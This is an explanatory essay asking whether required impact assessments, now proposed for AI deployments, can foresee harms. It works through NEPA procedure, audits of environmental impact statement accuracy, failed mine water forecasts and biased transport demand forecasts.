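# Can Required Impact Assessments Foresee the Harms of AI Deployments?

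## What is an impact assessment, and what counts as foreseeing a harm?

An impact assessment is a written prediction of what a proposed action will do, completed before anyone decides whether to go ahead. Governments have asked for these assessments for half a century, mostly for projects such as highways, dams and mines. In the United States the practice began with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, which requires federal agencies to assess environmental effects before they act. More recently, legislators have begun to ask for impact assessments before an organisation uses an AI system, such as one that sorts job applicants or screens welfare claims.

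Lawmakers applied the method to AI because they faced the same problem Congress had faced with highways and dams. The harms differ from case to case, and whoever proposes a project knows far more about it than any legislator. Requiring an assessment lets lawmakers demand care without first agreeing on what to ban.

How much care they get depends partly on whether the people who write assessments can predict what will happen. Environmental assessments provide the longest available record on that question. To interpret it, readers need to know something about what agencies have to write and have a rule for deciding when a written prediction was right.

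### The steps under NEPA

NEPA covers "major federal actions", which include what the government funds or permits as well as what it builds. So the Act also applies to a private company that needs a right-of-way across federal land. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, counts more than 100,000 actions a year under the Act.

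The agency first decides whether it needs to write anything. The statute, published in govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, exempts the agency if it has no authority to weigh environmental factors in the decision, or if the action falls within a categorical exclusion. Categorical exclusions are classes of actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment, such as routine repaving of an existing road. The Congressional Research Service explains that agencies drew up most of these classes by reviewing their own past activities and choosing those that had consistently done no significant damage. An action can lose its exclusion if there are extraordinary circumstances at its site.

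If no exclusion fits, and the agency expects no significant effect or does not know whether there will be one, it writes an environmental assessment, a public document of at most 75 pages due within one year. The agency then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or concludes that significant effects are likely and must write the full report, an environmental impact statement (EIS).

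An agency can also conclude that a project would do significant harm as first proposed, but that promised changes will keep its effects below the level that requires an EIS. This is called a mitigated finding of no significant impact, where mitigation means any measure meant to prevent or reduce a predicted harm. The finding legally allows the agency to rely on the promised changes instead of writing the full report. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, has issued guidance on using mitigation this way, according to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, a sourcebook from the federal body that studies administrative procedure.

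An agency that expects a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" has to write an environmental impact statement. It publishes a notice of intent, which must invite public comment on the likely impacts and on alternatives to the project. It consults other agencies and works out the effects of the proposal and of reasonable alternatives. Until April 2025, regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality first issued in 1978 also required it to publish a draft statement and invite comments on it. The final statement may run to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, not counting appendices. The agency has two years to finish it and can extend the deadline. The company that wants the project may prepare the document, provided the agency supervises the work, evaluates the result independently and takes responsibility for its contents. The agency decides on the project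 after the statement is complete.

Very few federal actions require a full impact statement. According to the Congressional Research Service, 95 percent or more have historically received exclusions, about 4 percent environmental assessments, and 1 percent or less impact statements. So for the great majority of actions, the only environmental forecast is a general one, based on the fact that actions of that type have not done much harm before. An agency can normally rely on existing data when choosing the level of review. The statute requires new research only where it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost and time are not unreasonable.

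The rules for NEPA reviews are changing. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations in April 2025 and left each agency to write its own procedures. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which amends NEPA and gives agencies until June 1, 2027 to rewrite those procedures, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The bill senators introduced in September let an agency combine several exclusions to cover one action and accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). That version kept all three levels of review. Any impact statement old enough to have been compared with what actually happened was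 written under the earlier rules.

### What the Act leaves the agency free to do

NEPA requires agencies to consider harms but does not forbid them. An agency can report that a reservoir will flood a valley, hear the objections, and still approve the reservoir. The Supreme Court has held that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and in 2025, in a case about a Utah railway, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called it "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews* reported. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which four senators offered in November for the bill that became the 2026 Act, would put the same point into the statute. Under its text, the procedure produces "an informational document", and nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome".

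An agency that has followed NEPA's steps has complied with NEPA, however much damage the project causes. Other laws can still stop the reservoir. For example, a project may need a permit under the Clean Water Act, which sets its own limits.

### Three aims

People who argue about impact assessments often have different purposes in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* describes two aims for the Act, making agencies consider every significant environmental effect before they proceed and informing the public. In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen describes the underlying goal as better environmental outcomes, which the Act pursues by forcing agencies to disclose the consequences they expect. Neither account lists accurate prediction as an aim, though both seem to rely on a fair amount of it.

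One is predicting effects. The test here is a comparison between what the authors wrote and what later happened.

Another is to improve the decision. An agency might choose a better route for a road because writing the assessment forced its engineers to compare four routes, even if every number in the document turned out wrong. It might also produce an accurate forecast and ignore it. Judging whether the assessment improved the decision requires knowing what the agency would have done without it, which is much harder to establish than whether a forecast came true.

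The last purpose is to create a record for accountability. If an agency writes that a mine will not pollute a river, people downstream can cite that statement ten years later. A wrong forecast serves this purpose about as well as a right one, and arguably better. But the record must be precise, and an agency that expects a lawsuit may have reasons to be vague.

We can learn little about one of these aims from evidence about another. Assessments may well improve decisions, for example, but that would not make poor forecasts any better. The title question, whether required assessments can foresee harm, concerns the first aim. The other two matter most for judging whether assessments are worth having anyway.

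### A definition that someone can test

An assessment foresaw a particular harm if it stated before the decision that the harm was likely, specified who or what would suffer it, roughly how badly, and by when, and the harm then occurred more or less within those bounds.

This is stricter than ordinary usage and differs from the legal phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which concerns what an agency had a duty to examine. In the Utah railway case, the Supreme Court held that an agency need not analyse the effects of separate projects that it judges remote in time and place, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) explains. An agency could leave out those effects and comply fully with the law, yet still fail to foresee a harm that someone suffered.

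With the definition fixed, any given harm falls into one of four boxes.

| | The harm occurred | The harm did not occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The authors predicted it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The authors did not predict it** | Miss | Correct silence |

Judging an assessment only by how many harms it predicted would reward listing every conceivable disaster. One assessment might list 40 warnings, of which four come true, and miss a fifth harm. It included 80 percent of the harms that occurred, but only 10 percent of its warnings came true. A second assessment might list five warnings, of which three come true, and miss two harms, which gives 60 percent on both measures. Which one did better depends on how bad a needless precaution is compared with an unforeseen harm, and no formula can settle that. A reader of the first assessment would also have struggled to know which four warnings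 to act on.

Correct silence, when an assessment doesn't predict a harm and the harm never happens, is hard to count because the possible examples are endless. Counting it makes sense only against a fixed list, such as the effects a checklist required the assessment to consider. A finding of no significant impact is different because the agency has explicitly predicted that significant harm will not occur. If such harm follows, the assessment has fairly clearly missed it.

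Predictions that state a probability need a different kind of check. If an agency puts the chance of a spill at 30 percent, neither a spill nor its absence proves the agency wrong. One would have to collect many 30 percent forecasts and see whether about three in ten came true.

Two kinds of prediction do not fit the table. Some are too vague to check. "Impacts on wildlife may occur," for example, is compatible with anything from the death of one animal to the loss of every animal in a forest. Others are precise but lack the data needed to check them, such as a groundwater forecast when nobody ever measures the groundwater. An auditable prediction is specific enough for a later reader to check and has enough later data to check it against.

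The other hard case to score is a harm that did not occur because the prediction led to a fix. In the records it looks the same as a false alarm, though it may be the best result an assessment can have. Counting every predicted harm that did not occur as a false alarm would therefore be unfair to assessors, but if they got credit for all of them, no prediction could count as wrong. Someone has to find out whether the agency made the fix and whether the harm would have occurred without it.

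A mitigated finding of no significant impact is a forecast that the effects will stay below the threshold if the agency does what it has promised. When the agency keeps its promise, the forecast is right if the effects stay low and wrong if serious harm follows. If nobody carries out the promised measure, the outcome doesn't test the forecast.

### A road and a benefits system

Suppose a highway agency wants to build a bypass around a small town, across a wet meadow, and a welfare office wants a system that scores benefit claims for fraud risk and holds payment on the highest-scoring claims until a clerk reviews them. Each writes an impact assessment first. Some years later, an auditor compares each assessment with what happened.

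| Outcome | The road | The benefits system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit | The agency predicted that noise at the nearest houses would pass 65 decibels within a year. Meters there read 68. | The office predicted that the system would wrongly hold seasonal workers' claims at twice the usual rate. A re-check of held claims found about that. |
| False alarm | The agency predicted that drainage would lower nearby wells by a metre. The wells kept their level with no fix. | The office predicted a month-long backlog for clerks. They kept up without extra staff. |
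| Miss | Nobody predicted that a warehouse would open at the new junction and send its trucks past the school. | Nobody predicted that honest claimants would give up when a letter asked them for more papers. |
| Correct silence | The checklist included landslides. The agency predicted none on flat ground, and none occurred. | The checklist included delays to low-scoring claims. The office predicted none, and those payments went out on time. |
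| Too vague to check | "The road may alter the character of the area." | "The system could raise fairness concerns." |
| Fix after a prediction | The agency predicted that traffic would kill most of the meadow's toads, so it built tunnels. The toads survived. | The office predicted that the system would confuse claimants who share a name, so it added a check on birth dates. No mix-ups appeared. |

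The last row takes the most work to assess. Perhaps the toads would have survived without tunnels, in which case the warning was a false alarm and the agency wasted its money. The auditor could count toads in the tunnels or look at a similar road without tunnels, but can't build the bypass again without them. The welfare office, by contrast, can rerun its old claims with the birth-date check switched off and count the mix-ups, if it has kept those claims and the old version of the software.

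In most of the other rows, the road's harms are easier to detect. Anyone can measure the noise by setting up a meter beside the road. In the office's files, a wrongly held claim looks just like a rightly held one until somebody reinvestigates the claimant, so even the hit in the table depended on a re-check that the office might never have paid for. The people who gave up are even harder to find because their files show only a withdrawn claim. A manager who wanted to show that the system worked could easily count each withdrawal as a fraud prevented.

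## How accurate have environmental impact statements been?

Researchers who checked old impact statements found few predictions that were plainly wrong, and not many that were both precise and right. Most of the evidence comes from three audits, one each in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, the most recent published in 2000. Their results seem to conflict, with few errors found in the American statements, 44 percent accuracy in the Australian ones and 79 percent in the British ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how the auditors handled predictions that couldn't be checked because they were too vague or nobody had collected the data.

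### The American statements

Until the mid-1980s, most audits were case studies of a single project, such as the University of Wisconsin's study of the Columbia generating station. A few covered four projects. The much larger American audit, published in 1987, compared 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 environmental impact statements with what had happened.

Relatively few of those forecasts were inaccurate, and even fewer impacts came as a surprise. But only 30 percent of the impacts, about 72 of the 239, were close to the forecast without any qualification. Almost as many forecasts were judged acceptable mainly because they were vague.

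Those two groups make up a little under 60 percent of the sample. Few of the remaining forecasts were wrong, so many were presumably partly right, for example because they correctly predicted the direction of an effect but not its size.

Counting a vague forecast as accurate is defensible, since nothing that happened contradicted it, but it gives the author credit for saying very little. Dropping the vague forecasts leaves a bit over 70 percent of the sample and raises the share that came close without qualification from 30 percent to a little over 40 percent, which is still less than half.

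The data were also a problem, because an auditor who arrives years later has to rely on whatever measurements other people happened to take. The 1987 results include an explicit warning about this.

### How Buckley measured accuracy

R. C. Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian statements excluded vague predictions and included only quantified, testable ones. Buckley treated a prediction as a hypothesis that monitoring data can test, about how an ecosystem will respond to a disturbance.

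Each prediction received a score for closeness. Buckley took the predicted and the actual figure, divided the smaller by the larger, and expressed the result as a percentage:

accuracy = (smaller figure ÷ larger figure) × 100

Suppose a company predicts that its mine will release 10 tonnes of salt a year into a creek. The prediction scores 100 percent if the mine releases 10 tonnes, 50 percent if it releases either 5 or 20, and 1 percent if it releases 1,000.

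The Australian predictions scored 44 percent on average, with a standard error of 5 points. A prediction that is off by a factor of about 2.3 scores 44 percent, so a middling prediction was off by roughly that much. But the scores varied widely. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (2000) reports that a few predictions were off by a factor of more than 100, which corresponds to a score below 1 percent.

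The same article misreads Buckley's 44 percent when it suggests that a decision-maker would have done better by flipping a coin. A coin flip gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, but it can't estimate the tonnage of salt in a creek to within a factor of 2.3. The 44 percent is the average degree of closeness of the predictions, not the share that were right. In principle, every prediction could have scored 44 percent.

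Buckley also found that predictions tended to be less accurate when they underestimated the impact. Accuracy averaged 33 percent where the impact was worse than predicted, which corresponds to harm about three times as large as the forecast, and 53 percent where the impact was as severe as predicted or milder. Given the overall average of 44 percent, the impact must have been worse than predicted in roughly 45 percent of cases.

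That pattern would be worrying, because underestimates are the errors that hurt people, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Any prediction that was exactly right scored 100 percent and went into the "as severe or milder" group, so part of the gap comes from how Buckley defined the groups. The standard errors are also large, at 9 points for the lower figure and 6 for the higher. Buckley reported the difference as statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the 20-point gap is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference.

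The score also penalises caution. A company that predicts 100 tonnes to be safe and then releases 20 scores 20 percent, the same as a company that predicts 20 and releases 100. A regulator would consider the second error worse, because it may kill the fish in the creek, whereas the first costs the company some money on unnecessary precautions.

Buckley's 44 percent is the average score of at most about 100 predictions. Scores between 0 and 100 that average 44 can have a standard deviation of at most about 50, and with that much spread, a standard error of 5 requires about 100 predictions. If the scores were less spread out, there were fewer predictions. Buckley reviewed 181 statements, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer, which took the figure from a British ecologist's summary. On average, then, each statement supplied less than one numerical prediction that Buckley could test.

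### The British predictions

The British audit covers the most predictions of the three and is the easiest to recalculate. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects that had received planning permission. The researchers visited the sites, interviewed people and reviewed documents to find out what had happened.

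The auditors could check 488 of the predictions, or 56 percent. They judged 383 of these accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not check the other 377, mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and what they call time dependency, which presumably covers effects that had not yet appeared or had already passed at the time of the audit.

The result depends heavily on what one does with those 377 predictions.

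| Treatment of the 377 unauditable predictions | Calculation | Share accurate or nearly accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 383 of 488 | 78% |
| Count all of them as wrong | 383 of 865 | 44% |
| Count all of them as right | 760 of 865 | 88% |

(The paper's abstract prints 79 percent for the top row, but 383 divided by 488 is 78.48 percent, which rounds to 78.)

Nearly four in five of the checkable predictions in the British statements held up, but the auditors could confirm 44 percent of all 865 predictions. Both figures are correct, so the same audit can be used to praise the statements or to criticise them. The British 44 percent is not comparable with Buckley's 44 percent for Australia, which is an average score rather than a share of predictions.

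Audits usually leave out predictions that can't be checked, which in effect assumes that those predictions were as accurate as the rest. This may be about right for predictions that couldn't be checked for lack of data. Whether a council measured the noise beside a new road, for example, has little to do with whether the noise forecast was any good. The assumption is harder to accept for vague predictions. A forecaster who is unsure about an effect has a reason to hedge instead of giving a number, so I would expect vague wording to be more common where forecasters knew less.

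More monitoring could have made it possible to check the predictions that lacked data, but not the vague ones, which cannot count as hits under the previous section's definition of foresight. So 88 percent is an upper limit, which the British statements could have reached only if none of the unchecked predictions were vague. Wood and colleagues list vagueness among the main reasons that predictions could not be checked. The 44 percent is a lower limit and probably too low, since some of the unmeasured predictions must have been right.

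The three audits therefore treated vague forecasts differently. The American auditors counted many of them as accurate, the British auditors set them aside, and Buckley excluded them from the sample. An auditor who applied the American rule to the British statements would have reported a figure between 78 and 88 percent from the same predictions and outcomes.

All of these figures are also limited to projects that went ahead. If an authority refuses a project because its impact statement predicts serious damage, auditors cannot check whether that prediction was right.

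### Impacts that nobody predicted

The percentages so far are about predictions and don't show how many harms the statements left out, which matters at least as much to the people who live nearby. The British result looks excellent on this point because Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across all 28 projects.

Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, studied six projects in Western Australia and recorded both the predictions and the impacts that occurred. Of the 75 impacts, the statements had predicted 57 percent accurately and 29 percent inaccurately. The other 14 percent, or ten to eleven impacts, were unexpected, which is nearly two per project, compared with about one for every five projects in Britain.

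The British authors may have been better at predicting impacts, but the number of unpredicted impacts an audit finds also depends on how hard the auditor looks and how broadly the statement was worded. Monitoring programmes usually measure the things that the statement mentioned, so they tend to miss effects that nobody thought of. If a statement warns of "impacts on water quality", an auditor can count almost any later problem in the river as predicted. A low count of unpredicted impacts is decent evidence that the authors considered the right topics, but much weaker evidence that they foresaw the particular harms.

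Morrison-Saunders also objects to scoring predictions at all, or at least to relying on the score, because most audits give every prediction the same weight. A statement that gets a set of minor, reversible effects right but fails to deal with one major, permanent effect will score very well, even though the environment may be in bad shape. The objection seems right to me about the published percentages, because none of the three headline figures is weighted by the size of the harm.

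The same audit shows why a wrong prediction need not lead to a bad outcome. One of the six projects was a seven-metre-high dam on a seasonal brook where lampreys travel upstream to spawn. The assessment predicted that the lampreys would get past the dam by moving overland, helped by suitable vegetation beside the wall, but the shape of the wall and the earthworks stopped them. The managers saw this and filled cracks, smoothed sharp corners and laid mesh to guide the animals. Later monitoring indicated that the changes worked. The prediction still counts as an error, but someone who cares mainly about lampreys might be fairly content with the assessment, since the managers knew from it what to watch.

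In Western Australia, 28 of the 31 impacts that needed a response received one. The impact statements had predicted 18 of those 28 inaccurately or not at all.

Prevention can make assessments look less accurate than they were. Of the 340 predictions in the six assessments, 38 percent had a corresponding impact, 44 percent had none, and 18 percent could not be checked for lack of information. In about a third of the cases where no impact followed, Morrison-Saunders found that a management measure had averted it. An audit that checked only whether impacts occurred would have counted those warnings as false alarms. For example, the first stage of a mineral sands plant had given off bad smells because its pollution controls performed poorly. For the second stage, the company proposed better equipment on both halves of the plant and predicted that total emissions would fall even though capacity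 would double. Odour complaints became occasional. Unlike most forecasters, the company could learn from the same kind of plant already operating next door.

### The favourable reading and the unfavourable one

The environmental lawyer Michael Gerrard reads this literature favourably, and much of it supports him. Few of the American forecasts were wrong, more than three quarters of the British ones that could be checked were right or nearly right, and surprises were uncommon in both countries.

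Buckley's result appears to conflict with that view, because predictions were typically off by a factor of two or more, and by about three where the harm was worse than expected. But the two sides disagree less about the facts than it appears, because a forecast can do well on one side's test and badly on the other's. For example, a statement might predict a moderate rise in dust around a quarry, of 20 micrograms per cubic metre, when the actual rise turns out to be 50. An auditor who asks whether dust increased would record a correct prediction, while Buckley's method would score it as 40 percent accurate, because the predicted rise was 40 percent of the actual one.

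The right test of accuracy depends on the decision. If officials want to know whether to worry about dust at all, a forecast that gets the topic and the direction right is useful, and Gerrard's reading applies. If they want to know whether the dust will stay below a health limit of 40, the forecast was misleading. Many decisions that follow an impact statement are of the second kind, since the legal question is often whether an effect crosses a threshold.

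The favourable reading also relies on the least demanding forecasts. The low error rate in the American audit includes forecasts that passed because they were vague, and there were nearly as many of these as forecasts that were clearly close. Buckley's sample has the opposite bias because it includes only authors who gave numbers, and they are judged more strictly than authors who avoided them. That is no reason to conclude that the vague forecasts were better.

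On balance, the audits suggest that impact statements usually identify the kinds of harm a project will cause but are much less dependable about how large the harm will be. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, similarly describes the results of the few existing studies as mixed, with impacts rarely missed altogether but often over- or under-predicted. It also notes that authors tend to leave out how uncertain they are, partly because they want to appear confident, so readers can't easily tell reliable numbers from guesses.

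### Audits since 2015

Newer audits exist, but they are small, and none repeats the national samples of the earlier ones.

The most favourable result comes from South Africa. *Effective Impact Prediction*, a master's dissertation by Molefe, used audit reports, interviews and aerial photographs to compare predicted and actual impacts at three large projects of the state electricity company Eskom: the Kusile and Medupi power stations and the Ingula pumped-storage scheme. It found that 85 percent of the predictions were accurate and that 91 percent of the impacts that occurred had been predicted.

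These scores are high, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. The audit mostly checked whether each kind of impact occurred, which is a looser test than checking how close a predicted number came. The projects were also still under way, so the audit provided little evidence about the effects of running a coal plant for decades. Molefe suggests that some of the predictions were wrong because consultants listed many impacts in the hope of leaving none out. That strategy raises the 91 percent figure but lowers the 85 percent figure, and it gives officials a longer list to sort through. The dissertation also describes several other small South African audits, including one of a shopping mall and one of four sites in Cape Town, which also found the predictions mostly accurate.

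In 2018 and 2019, researchers compared forecasts for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, with what happened during the first two and a half years of main construction. They counted a numerical forecast as accurate if the outcome came within 10 percent of it. Forecasts about jobs, transport and community services did well, but those about housing were less accurate. More of the incoming workers rented privately than the developer had predicted, and more settled in the town of Bridgwater. Nobody had expected that some workers would annoy residents by parking in nearby villages.

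However, the researchers could not judge the forecasts for much of the physical environment, because there was no public monitoring information. Many of the housing forecasts were also hard to check, because they described the peak of construction, which had not arrived, and gave no figures for the years before it. So even one of the largest construction projects in Europe, with an unusually detailed set of commitments, lacked the information needed to check many of its forecasts, the same kind of gap that Wood and colleagues had found two decades earlier.

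The worst recent results concern benefits. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the promised and actual economic returns of three coal mines in British Columbia, all in the critical habitat of endangered caribou. The mines delivered 59 percent of the forecast employment and 34 percent of the forecast corporate tax revenue, which are also the accuracy scores that Buckley's formula would give those forecasts. These percentages don't measure how well the assessments predicted the harm to caribou. But officials often approve a mine after judging that its benefits outweigh its damage, and an inflated forecast of benefits can distort that comparison even when the forecast of damage is correct.

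### How much evidence there is

The American and British audits together cover 57 projects, while American agencies alone have written thousands of impact statements. The only broad audit of the American statements is almost forty years old, and the British audit is 26 years old. Models and data have improved since then, so it is reasonable to expect better forecasts today, but no audit of similar size shows whether they are better.

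The American evidence also leaves out most of what NEPA covers, because the 1987 audit examined only full impact statements, not the far more numerous cases in which an agency judged that no statement was needed. Those cases might well have a better record, since most of them are routine, but auditors would also be least likely to notice an unexpected harm in them.

*Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts* (Reichgott, 2006), a research proposal from an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, states that there was "limited or no information" on how accurate NEPA predictions had been. It proposed comparing forecasts with results for 20 completed transport projects, some of them controversial, covering induced traffic, stormwater, wildlife corridors and other effects. The work would have taken less than a year and cost between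 $100,000 and $249,000. The proposal is now listed as archived.

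## Why do the forecasts miss?

Forecasts most often miss because forecasters trust planned safeguards too much, know too little about the site, or work for someone who gains from a favourable forecast. Companies also change their projects after approval. Hardly anyone compares the forecast with the result, so the same mistakes recur.

The most detailed evidence comes from American metal mines. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) compared the water forecasts in environmental reviews of 25 mines with later measurements. At 19 of the mines, mining had pushed pollution in streams or groundwater above a water quality standard. At 16, measures meant to protect the water had failed.

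Earthworks, a group that campaigns against damage from mining, published the study. The researchers also chose mines partly because their water data were easy to get, and they acknowledge that mines with known pollution usually have more data. They tried to offset this by including mines without notable problems, and the 25 they chose are broadly similar to the other mines they reviewed in climate, mining method and distance from streams. Still, 76 percent is probably too high for American mines in general. Their choice of mines should matter less for the causes of failure, which they traced mine by mine.

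### Faith in mitigation

Most of the mine reviews contained two forecasts of what would happen to the water, one with no protective measures and one with the company's liners, drains and treatment plants installed. At the mines that later broke a standard, the forecast without protective measures was usually more accurate.

| | Mines that broke a standard | Of these, forecast low impact without mitigation | Of these, forecast low impact with mitigation |
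| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface water | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Groundwater | 13 | 2 | 10 |

Looking only at mines with breaches favours the more pessimistic forecasts. The forecasts that assumed mitigation would work were right at all seven mines where the researchers found no breach in surface water, but they missed the breach at 11 others.

The forecast for Grouse Creek, a gold mine in Idaho, for example, missed because it relied on safeguards that failed. In 1992 the US Forest Service recognised that cyanide could escape from the pond that would hold the mine's processing waste. It considered harm unlikely because the pond would have a liner, with drains underneath to collect any leaks. Mining began in 1994. By 1995 the liner had leaked, the drains had not caught everything, and monitoring had detected cyanide in both the groundwater and the surface water.

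Leaks and spills of this kind were the most common failure, occurring at nine mines. At four, the company had tried to separate acid-producing rock or mix it with neutralising rock, but failed. At three, the necessary measure was inadequate or missing.

Forecasters in other countries show similar confidence. *Scientific Shortcomings in Environmental Impact Statements Internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, including Brazil, Queensland, and England and Wales. About 13 of the statements rated impacts both before and after mitigation. Of the 447 impacts in these statements that were significant at first and had some measure attached, the consultants rated 425, or 95 percent, as no longer significant afterwards. Yet none of the 68 statements assessed both how well the measures would work and how uncertain that was. Some measures barely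 committed anyone to act, with wording such as "where feasible". Singh and colleagues found that the consultants' confidence was unsupported, but they did not check whether the measures later failed.

A forecaster can also be right to trust each mitigation measure and still be wrong about the project as a whole. In an invented example, a mine relies on ten measures, each with a 90 percent chance of working, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. About 65 percent of such mines would therefore have at least one failure, even though a consultant who marked each risk as solved would be right nine times out of ten.

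### Poor knowledge of the site

Kuipers and colleagues found that at 11 of the 25 mines, the company had not understood the chemistry of its rock well enough. At six, it had misjudged the water, for example by overestimating how much a stream would dilute pollution.

The chemistry matters mainly because of acid drainage. Many metal ores contain sulfides, which produce sulfuric acid when mining exposes them to air and water. The acid dissolves toxic metals out of the rock. Nine of the mines developed acid drainage, and the reviews for eight of them had either predicted a low potential for it or given no information.

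The Zortman and Landusky gold mines in Montana, which the study treats as one case, had this problem. In 1979 federal and state agencies wrote an impact statement for them without any chemical tests of the rock. The company planned to mine only oxide ore, in which weathering has already used up most of the sulfides, so the agencies expected little acid. They were more concerned about cyanide, which the company would trickle through heaps of ore to dissolve the gold. They expected no measurable effect on streams with liners, ditches and barriers in place.

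A 1990 mine assessment included tests showing that some of the rock would produce acid and some would neutralise it. The assessors combined the samples into a composite and concluded that widespread acid drainage was unlikely. But the composite represented the average for the whole mine, while rain runs through individual dumps. A dump full of sulfide rock can turn acid however much neutralising rock lies elsewhere on the property.

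In 1993 the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency managing the land, cited the operator for breaking its promise to keep high-sulfide waste out of the dumps. By then the water from one dump had at times fallen to a pH of 3.9. In Sullivan Creek, below an ore heap the company had built in 1991, monitors measured a pH between 2.6 and 2.8, about as acidic as vinegar.

The agencies underestimated the acid drainage even after they had seen it. In 1996 they predicted that 211 to 419 gallons a minute would need treatment over the next 20 years. In 2005 the treatment plants handled an average of 490 gallons a minute. By then the owner had gone bankrupt, and the agencies' 2001 plan was to treat the water forever. That plan has worked for most of the streams, but by 2005 the water in one, Swift Gulch, was getting worse.

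Kuipers and colleagues attribute this case to unrepresentative rock samples and an underestimate of storm size. They don't count it among the 16 failures of mitigation, although the sulfide waste in the dump looks like one. The causes overlap, and several can apply to a single mine.

The nitrate forecast for the Stillwater mine, also in Montana, was accurate. Modelling predicted that the mine's nitrate would reach at most 0.70 milligrams per litre in the river, and the increases peaked at about 0.7, below the limit of 1.0. It is presumably easier to predict how much a river will dilute nitrate than how rock will behave once it is mined.

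### Interested forecasters

Developers normally pay the consultants who write their impact statements. In all but one of the 68 statements that Singh and colleagues reviewed, local people and other affected groups had no part in deciding which impacts were significant. The consultants relied mostly on their own judgement, and 69 percent of the statements did not clearly explain how the consultants had reached it. The typical statement reported only two significant impacts from the project itself. This low number might reflect the consultants' conflict of interest, but Singh and colleagues could not measure its effect. They also offer an innocent explanation, that the most harmful projects may drop out before anyone writes a statement.

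Transport forecasts provide better evidence because railways usually face stiffer competition for public money than roads do, so their promoters have more reason to exaggerate. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecast and actual first-year traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries.

More than nine in ten of the rail forecasts were too high, by 106 percent on average, so about 49 passengers came for every 100 forecast. These figures leave out two German lines that were statistical outliers. Including them lowers the average overestimate to 65 percent. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20 percent, but they erred in both directions. About 21 percent of the roads carried much less traffic than forecast, and 28 percent carried much more.

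Honest uncertainty could explain the errors in the road forecasts, but probably not those in the rail forecasts. The researchers also collected explanations for the errors, and "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common for rail but not among the main ones for roads. Some of these explanations came from other researchers rather than the people who ran the projects, so they are weaker evidence than admissions would be.

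Rail cost forecasts also tend to be too low, which helps the promoter. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg gives their average error as 44.7 percent. A line that matched both averages would cost about three times as much per passenger as planned.

Mining companies have a similar reason to overstate benefits, because promising more jobs improves their chance of approval. The three British Columbia coal mines that Collard and colleagues audited fell far short of their job and tax forecasts. The province's mining association called the study "outdated" and said it gave an inaccurate picture, according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*.

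Approved forecasts can underestimate harm on average even if every forecaster is honest. Maest, Kuipers and colleagues (2006) point out in *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites* that, with few exceptions, regulators could not have approved a mine whose impact statement predicted unacceptable water quality. Suppose 100 proposed mines would each release 11 units of a pollutant, against a limit of 10. Honest forecasters miss by two units, half too high and half too low. Regulators reject the 50 mines with a forecast of 13 and approve the 50 with a forecast of 9. Every mine that opens then pollutes more than forecast, although the forecasters as a group had no bias.

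### Correcting random error and bias

Random error scatters forecasts on both sides of the truth, while bias pushes them in one direction. The transport data contain both, and it is possible to work out how much each contributes:

typical miss = √(average error² + spread²)

Here the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the projects differ from their own average.

| For every 100 passengers or vehicles forecast | Rail | Road |
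| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | 51 too few came | 10 too many came |
| Spread | 28 | 44 |
| Typical miss | 59 | 45 |
| Typical miss after correcting the average | 28 | 44 |

The rail forecasts were further off but also more consistent, so they would have been easier to fix. Planners could have halved every one of them and removed about half of the typical miss. Adjusting the road forecasts would have achieved almost nothing, because they were nearly right on average. (With the two German lines included, the correction helps rail less, reducing the typical miss from 66 to 52.)

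Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend a method called reference class forecasting, which makes this kind of correction. The planner finds similar projects that are already finished, looks at how they turned out, and places the new project within that range. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them was an expert who knew of other such teams. When a colleague asked how those teams had fared, he recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish its curriculum.

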